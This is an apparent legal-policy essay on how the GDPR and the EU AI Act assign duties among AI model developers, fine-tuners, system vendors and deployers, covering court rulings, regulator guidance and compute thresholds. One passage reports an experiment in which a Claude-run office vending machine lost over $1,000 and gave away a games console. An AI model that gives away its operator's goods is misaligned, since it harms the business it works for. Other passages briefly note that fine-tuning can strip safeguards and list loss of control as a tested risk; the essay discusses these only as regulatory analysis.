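The EU's Court of Justice has read "controller" broadly for over a decade. In *Google Spain* (2014), Google argued that its search engine did not control the personal data on other people's web pages. The Court disagreed, partly because search results can significantly affect people's privacy.

*Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018) extended this to a company that had no access to the data. A German education company ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook used cookies to collect data about the page's visitors and gave the company anonymous statistics. The Court held that the company was a joint controller with Facebook because it had set up the page and chosen criteria for the statistics.

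In *Fashion ID* (2019), the case about the shop with a "Like" button, the Court added a limit by holding that the shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with visitors' data after receiving it. In *IAB Europe* (2024), the Court found that an advertising trade body was a joint controller because it had written the rules its members used to record people's consent choices. Duhs explains that joint controllers' decisions need only converge, as long as each has a tangible effect on the purposes and means of the processing.

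Duhs, a partner at the law firm Marks & Clerk, infers that courts may treat the supplier of a technology as a controller if it profoundly affects people's rights. These judgments support the ICO's position because they show that a company can be a controller through its influence, without seeing any data. But the parties in those cases had their own reasons for the processing. The education company and the shop wanted publicity, and the trade body was promoting its members' advertising business. The Court has not decided whether a developer that only earns a fee has such a purpose.

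Michal Bobek, the advocate general who advised the Court in *Fashion ID*, warned that if making processing possible were enough for joint control, internet providers and even electricity suppliers might be joint controllers. The legal scholar Christopher Millard made the same complaint in an article that Duhs cites, "At this rate, everyone will be a [joint] controller of personal data!"

The limit in *Fashion ID* answers part of this objection, because an electricity supplier has no say in any particular stage of the processing. A model developer is harder to exclude because its decisions affect every answer the model gives, so dividing the processing into stages does not separate its influence from the customer's.

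### What French, Swedish and EU regulators say

Regulators agree most about who the controller is during training. When a company trains a language model for its chatbot on public web data, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, treats the company as the controller for reusing any personal data in that material, because it chose both the purpose and the data. The same applies to a company that fine-tunes someone else's model with a dataset it compiled for its own purposes. A body that publishes a dataset and a company that reuses it are, in principle, separate controllers.

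The CNIL's list of the "essential means", the decisions that make a company a controller, includes the hardware and software used for the processing and their security. The ICO, in contrast, lets a processor choose the hardware, computing resources and cybersecurity arrangements. Read literally, the CNIL's list could turn almost any cloud company that picks its own software into a controller. This matters for closed-access models because the software is most of what the customer is buying.

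Sweden's authority, IMY, looked at what happens when a supplier adapts a model. IMY's *Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* (2026), a report on GDPR roles in fine-tuning, came out of a three-month pilot with the Swedish company Eggsplain. Fylgia's *Who is responsible for personal data when an AI model is fine-tuned?* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out three situations:

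- A supplier that fine-tunes a model with personal data for its own product development is likely to be the controller.
- A supplier that fine-tunes it for one customer, on that customer's instructions and for that customer's purposes, is generally a processor.
- A supplier and customer that jointly decide the purposes and essential means may be joint controllers.

IMY's starting point for work done for a customer is therefore closer to the industry's view than the ICO's is. But the two regulators were considering different kinds of supplier. IMY's pilot was part of a scheme aimed at small and medium-sized organisations, and a customer can direct a small supplier more easily than it can direct the developer of a closed-access model.

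The ICO and Fylgia agree that a supplier is a controller when it trains its own products on customers' data. Some respondents to the ICO's consultation had argued that the developer remains a processor because customers benefit from the improved model. The ICO rejected this, since a company that processes data for its own purposes is a controller for that processing, whoever else benefits. Fylgia therefore warns that a standard agreement calling the supplier a processor for everything may not be enough. The GDPR's roles give a clear answer here because the supplier has an obvious purpose of its own.

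The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) draft guidelines on web scraping cover an earlier stage, when private organisations collect data from the internet to train generative AI or hire someone to do it. The EDPB approaches roles in that collection case by case, but this does not settle who is responsible once a customer uses the finished model. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* that comments on the draft closed on 30 October 2026.

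### AI agents and the missing guidance

In October 2026, the ICO announced that ten AI developers, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The changes included clearer information and better ways for people to exercise their rights. The ICO also said current training practices still make it hard for developers to comply with the law.

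The ICO published a set of expectations for developers at the same time. Jameson's *Mind the gap* lists their five topics: transparency, lawful basis, people's rights, whether models contain personal data, and special category data, such as data about health or religion. The list does not include the allocation of roles between developers and customers.

The ICO raised that question instead in a call for evidence on AI agents, which closed on 20 November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence, five of them on accountability. In one, the ICO asks what developers should tell their customers so that the parties can set out who is controller and who is processor. The ICO plans to use the answers in its guidance and in a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

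Agents make the roles harder to assign because they can choose where to look for data and which other services to send it to. A controller normally decides who receives the data, but with an agent neither the developer nor the customer may have picked a particular recipient. *AdTech 3.0*, the ICO's November 2026 report on online advertising, says that organisations cannot pass their responsibility to an agent and that they need evidence of who is responsible for what, rather than labels or contractual assurances alone. These requirements keep an organisation responsible but do not determine which one.

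Companies in the EU are still waiting for joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act from the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board. In late 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor expected them early the next year (Andrews, *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*). By March 2026, an EU official promised a draft for consultation in the coming months, without waiting for changes to the laws (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). In June the draft was still expected soon, but there was no sign of it by early December.

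Until it appears, regulators have to work from older guidance. According to the legal site datenrecht.ch, IMY based its report on the Board's Guidelines 07/2020 on controllers and processors, which the Board completed in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

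## How the AI Act divides duties for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and the proposal did not mention general-purpose models. It assumed that each AI system had one provider and one user (deployer). Most of its duties applied only to high-risk systems, which it identified mainly by their intended purpose. A language model that can translate contracts, write software and compare CVs has no single intended purpose. Its developer would have counted as a provider, but hardly ever of a high-risk system, so almost none of the duties would have applied.

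### Seven value chains under the 2021 proposal

Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, sorted common AI businesses into seven types and asked who would have had the high-risk duties in each.

| Value chain | Who would have had the high-risk duties |
|---|---|
| A company builds a system and uses it itself | That company |
| A contractor builds a system for a client | The client, even if it does not fully understand the system |
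| A company sells access to its system but lets nobody change it | The seller |
| A vendor sells software that trains a model on the customer's data | Probably the vendor, but unclear |
| A vendor sells a system that keeps learning from the customer's data | The vendor, unless the learning counts as a substantial modification |
| One company trains a system and another fine-tunes it | The second company, if it creates the high-risk use; otherwise the first and possibly both |
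| A company combines several systems into one | The company that combines them, and the earlier developers for any system that was already high-risk |

In some of these chains, neither company could have assessed the system properly. When a vendor's software trains itself on a customer's data, the vendor never sees the data and the customer has little access to the code. General-purpose models cause a similar problem when a developer offers them only through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's over the internet. A customer that built a hiring tool on such a closed-access model would have had to vouch for something it could not inspect.

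Engler and Renda wanted the Act to discourage API access for high-risk uses, which would have kept most closed-access models out of hiring tools. The final Act does not discourage such access. They also argued that a duty should fall on whoever can best spot and reduce the risk, but with a general-purpose model the developer and its customer each have only part of the knowledge needed.

The member states' negotiators tried two opposite solutions. In November 2021 they proposed stating that general-purpose AI would not trigger the Act's requirements unless it had an intended purpose that the Act covered. In May 2022 they proposed applying many of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that could become part of a high-risk one, which included practically all of them. Small and medium-sized companies would have been exempt, as would providers that credibly excluded high-risk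 uses.

After ChatGPT's release, companies that built systems on other companies' models argued that they could not answer for risks inside those models, and model developers replied that some risks arose only in systems they did not control. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a CERRE paper (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), describes how legislators responded by giving models their own rules. The final Act therefore has three main layers: model providers, system providers and deployers. A company that builds its own model into its own product has the duties of both kinds of provider.

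### What model providers must do

The European Commission's guidelines give a rough test for which models are general-purpose. Its *General FAQ* explains that a model normally qualifies if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The total number of operations used in training is called training compute.

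Offering a general-purpose model through an API, a download or a chatbot counts as placing it on the market. The European Commission (2025) also counts internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that brings the model into the EU inside its own system becomes the model provider instead.

The main duties are in Article 53, whose amended text is on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, and Article 55.

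| Duty | Who receives the result | Does the open-source exemption apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Information on capabilities and limitations (Annex XII) | System providers that intend to build on the model | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
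| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | No named recipient | No |
| Summary of the training content | The public | No |
| Extra duties for models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Mainly the AI Office | No |

A model provider must tell downstream providers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, and input and output formats, and what a system needs to run it. It must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it selected the data. It must provide this information without waiting for a request, and the information must be enough for downstream providers to meet their own duties under the Act. The model provider may still protect its trade secrets, so how much information is enough is open to dispute.

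Under the copyright policy, the provider must identify and respect rightsholders' reservations against text and data mining of their works. To use the open-source exemption, it must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets others use, modify and share the model. The Commission adds that the provider must not charge for the model.

A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model lacks such capabilities despite meeting the threshold, but the Commission will not accept added safeguards as grounds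 for an exemption.

Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice describes these duties in more detail. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, its signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

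Model providers owe all these duties regardless of their customers' instructions. A vendor that builds a hiring tool on a model cannot order the model company to skip its copyright policy or excuse it from safety testing. The duties can also apply before the model has any customers. A GDPR processor's main duty is to follow the controller's orders, and model providers have no similar duty. The law also sets a minimum for the information they give customers, which customers cannot waive. The ICO's argument that developers' early choices give them lasting control leads to a similar result, but the duties under the AI Act do not depend on who determined the purposes of processing.

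### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

A company that fine-tunes another company's model may become a model provider itself. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the modification generally has to use more than one third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴ operations.

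Many developers do not publish their training compute. According to the law firm Freshfields, if a modifier does not know the figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff for becoming a provider is one third of the relevant legal threshold. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

| Original model | Original training compute | Line if the modifier knows the figure | Line if it cannot know or estimate it |
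|---|---|---|---|
| No systemic risk | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | About 3.3 × 10²² |
| Systemic risk | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

In both rows, the threshold is thirty times lower if the company modifying the model does not know how much compute was used to train the original. Suppose a vendor fine-tunes the smaller model with 5 × 10²² operations. It is far below the threshold if it knows the original figure, but becomes a model provider if it does not. The model company must include its computing resources in the documentation for the AI Office, but the Commission's list of what downstream providers must receive does not mention them. A vendor can therefore take on a provider's duties because the developer did not disclose the figure.

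Those duties are fairly light, since the new provider only has to document its changes and the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission. The test applies only to companies other than the original provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, anything the original provider later does to its model remains part of the same model, however much compute it uses.

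The obvious objection is that a small change can greatly alter a model's risk. A company could remove a model's safeguards, or train it in a narrow but dangerous skill, with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Meyers and colleagues argue similarly that distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger one's outputs, may produce a model that has the larger one's risks but falls below the legal thresholds.

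Supporters of compute thresholds reply that a company can measure compute objectively and early, and that outsiders can verify it. The test also allows some discretion. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the one-third figure as an indicative criterion for a significant change, so the Commission could in principle treat a company that removes safeguards as a provider even if it stays below that figure. But the Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third, so a company below it would have good reason to think it is not a provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

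A hiring vendor whose fine-tuning falls below the one-third threshold will still have the full high-risk duties for its tool from December 2027. The gap is larger for modified models that people use for general purposes, or that someone simply publishes. The one-third test is convenient for limiting paperwork on these models, but it measures their danger poorly.

### Dependence on information from upstream

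System providers need to know about a model's faults both before and after its release. Meyers and colleagues point out that the Act does not require providers of models without systemic risk to monitor them after release or report serious incidents, even fatal ones. Providers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents to the authorities, but no specific rule requires them to warn other customers. If one system provider discovers that a model invents criminal convictions for job applicants and tells the model provider, another system provider using the same model may never hear about it.

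Legislators may have chosen this to limit the burden on smaller model companies, since system providers are often better placed to tell whether a fault lies in the model or the system. For high-risk systems, the written agreement under Article 25(4) can fill the gap, if the vendor has enough bargaining power to insist on it.

Article 53 exempts providers of open-source models from preparing information for downstream companies, but Article 25(4) does not exempt general-purpose models, even free ones, from its requirement for a written agreement. Read literally, Article 25(4) means that a developer that puts its model online for anyone to download needs a written agreement with every company that builds the model into a high-risk system.

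Better documentation would not address every risk. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone connects a model to particular tools in a particular setting. But they think some problems, such as a tendency to reproduce sensitive training data, are best fixed in the model itself, because otherwise each customer would have to build its own overlapping safeguards.

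### Chains with several models

A single product may send each question to whichever of several models will answer it best, and one of those models may have been trained on another's outputs. Meyers and colleagues think the Act's chain of model, system and deployer is too simple for such products. They expect small system providers to struggle to get written agreements from every supplier, including those whose components matter little for safety.

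They also ask how the Act applies to model platforms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run services that offer other companies' models and the computing power to use them, and Microsoft's catalogue alone had more than 1,700 models in 2025. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains the provider. But a platform may be the only company that knows which customers use a faulty model, and the Act gives it no clear duty to warn them.

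Making one system provider responsible for the finished product at least gives regulators someone to approach, however many models the product contains. Meyers and colleagues accept this arrangement for the period before release because it avoids several companies doing the same compliance work.

### Agents whose purpose shifts in use

AI agents bring back the 2021 proposal's difficulty with intended purpose, but in systems rather than models. An employer might ask an office agent to fill a vacancy. The agent could write an advertisement, search for candidates, rank them and book interviews, moving in and out of a high-risk use within an hour. According to Meyers and colleagues, either the applicable rules change from task to task, or the provider makes the agent meet the high-risk rules throughout, even for tasks that legislators never considered high-risk.

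The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are closer to the second approach. Gardhouse and colleagues report that a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer would not be enough if the provider's other materials indicated that such uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable. It would therefore be harder for a company to advertise an agent as able to do anything while excluding recruitment only in the small print.

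It does not make the agent's behaviour easier to predict. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better than the first in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The stakes were trivial, but the result shows that a test in one workplace may reveal little about how an agent will behave in another.

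The Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which assumes that there is a correct answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing support has to balance competing priorities, and no single decision is clearly correct. For these reasons, Meyers and colleagues would give the deployer, which sets the agent's goals and permissions, more responsibility than the Act does. The rules for general-purpose models help with the most serious dangers, because the code of practice requires testing models with the tools that agents use. They do not cover an agent that treats job applicants unfairly.

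### Proposals for dividing the duties differently

Meyers and colleagues propose "value-chain neutrality", meaning that the law should not favour one arrangement of companies over another without a good reason, such as accountability. As a warning, they cite telecoms, where EU law once defined a communications service as mainly conveying signals. Internet calling services such as Skype therefore escaped rules that applied to telephone companies doing much the same job. Legislators eventually removed the distinction.

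For AI, the paper proposes keeping one main responsible company before release. After release, every company in the chain would have to share whatever the others needed to meet their duties and deal with incidents. This would help the second vendor in the example of the invented convictions. It would be harder to enforce, because a regulator would have to work out afterwards who should have told whom, and the paper calls for clearer consequences and a way to settle disputes. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the project. Both run model platforms and have an interest in flexible roles, although the proposal would also give such platforms new duties to share information.

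Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, keeps the Act's roles and sets out four principles for interpreting them:

- Control: whoever decides how the AI is designed or used should answer for those decisions.
- Foreseeability: whoever can reasonably anticipate a harm should work to prevent it.
- Benefit: whoever profits from the AI should bear a matching share of the burden.
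- Capability: whoever has the skills, resources and access to fix a problem should fix it.

If a hiring tool ranks women lower because of how the developer trained the underlying model, control and capability are reasons to hold the developer responsible. Foreseeability is more a reason to hold the vendor and the employer responsible, because they know that the tool ranks job applicants. All three benefit from the tool, so benefit does little to settle a dispute between them. When it is unclear whether a fine-tuner or the original developer should correct a fault, Teichmann relies on control and capability alone.

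He also uses control to explain the open-source exemption, since a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer direct their use. But the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, even though their developers lose just as much control when they release the weights. He says this is because the design choices behind a more powerful model have greater consequences. That is reasonable, but it depends on the severity of the possible harm, which is not one of his four principles.

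In 2023, BSA compared AI developers and deployers to controllers and processors. Its 2026 paper, *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, moves closer to the Act's structure by adding a third role for "integrators", which build someone else's model into their own software. An integrator knows what it changed, but usually can't see directly how the developer trained the model or how customers use the product. BSA still cites controllers and processors as a precedent, but now only for the general idea that duties should fit roles. It also counts companies that fine-tune models as integrators, but doesn't specify how much fine-tuning would make one a developer.

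### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the model providers' duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but legislators gave supervision of general-purpose models to a central regulator. Teichmann cites the legal scholar Philipp Hacker's view that the EU had learned from the GDPR, under which Ireland's data protection authority effectively set the pace of enforcement for all of Europe.

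On 24 August the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, concludes that the AI Office expects providers to have already classified their models, written their documentation, appointed any representative they need in the EU, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply.

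The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. The channel could help a vendor whose model provider withholds information. Model providers already owe vendors that information, well before the vendors' own high-risk duties begin. However, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.
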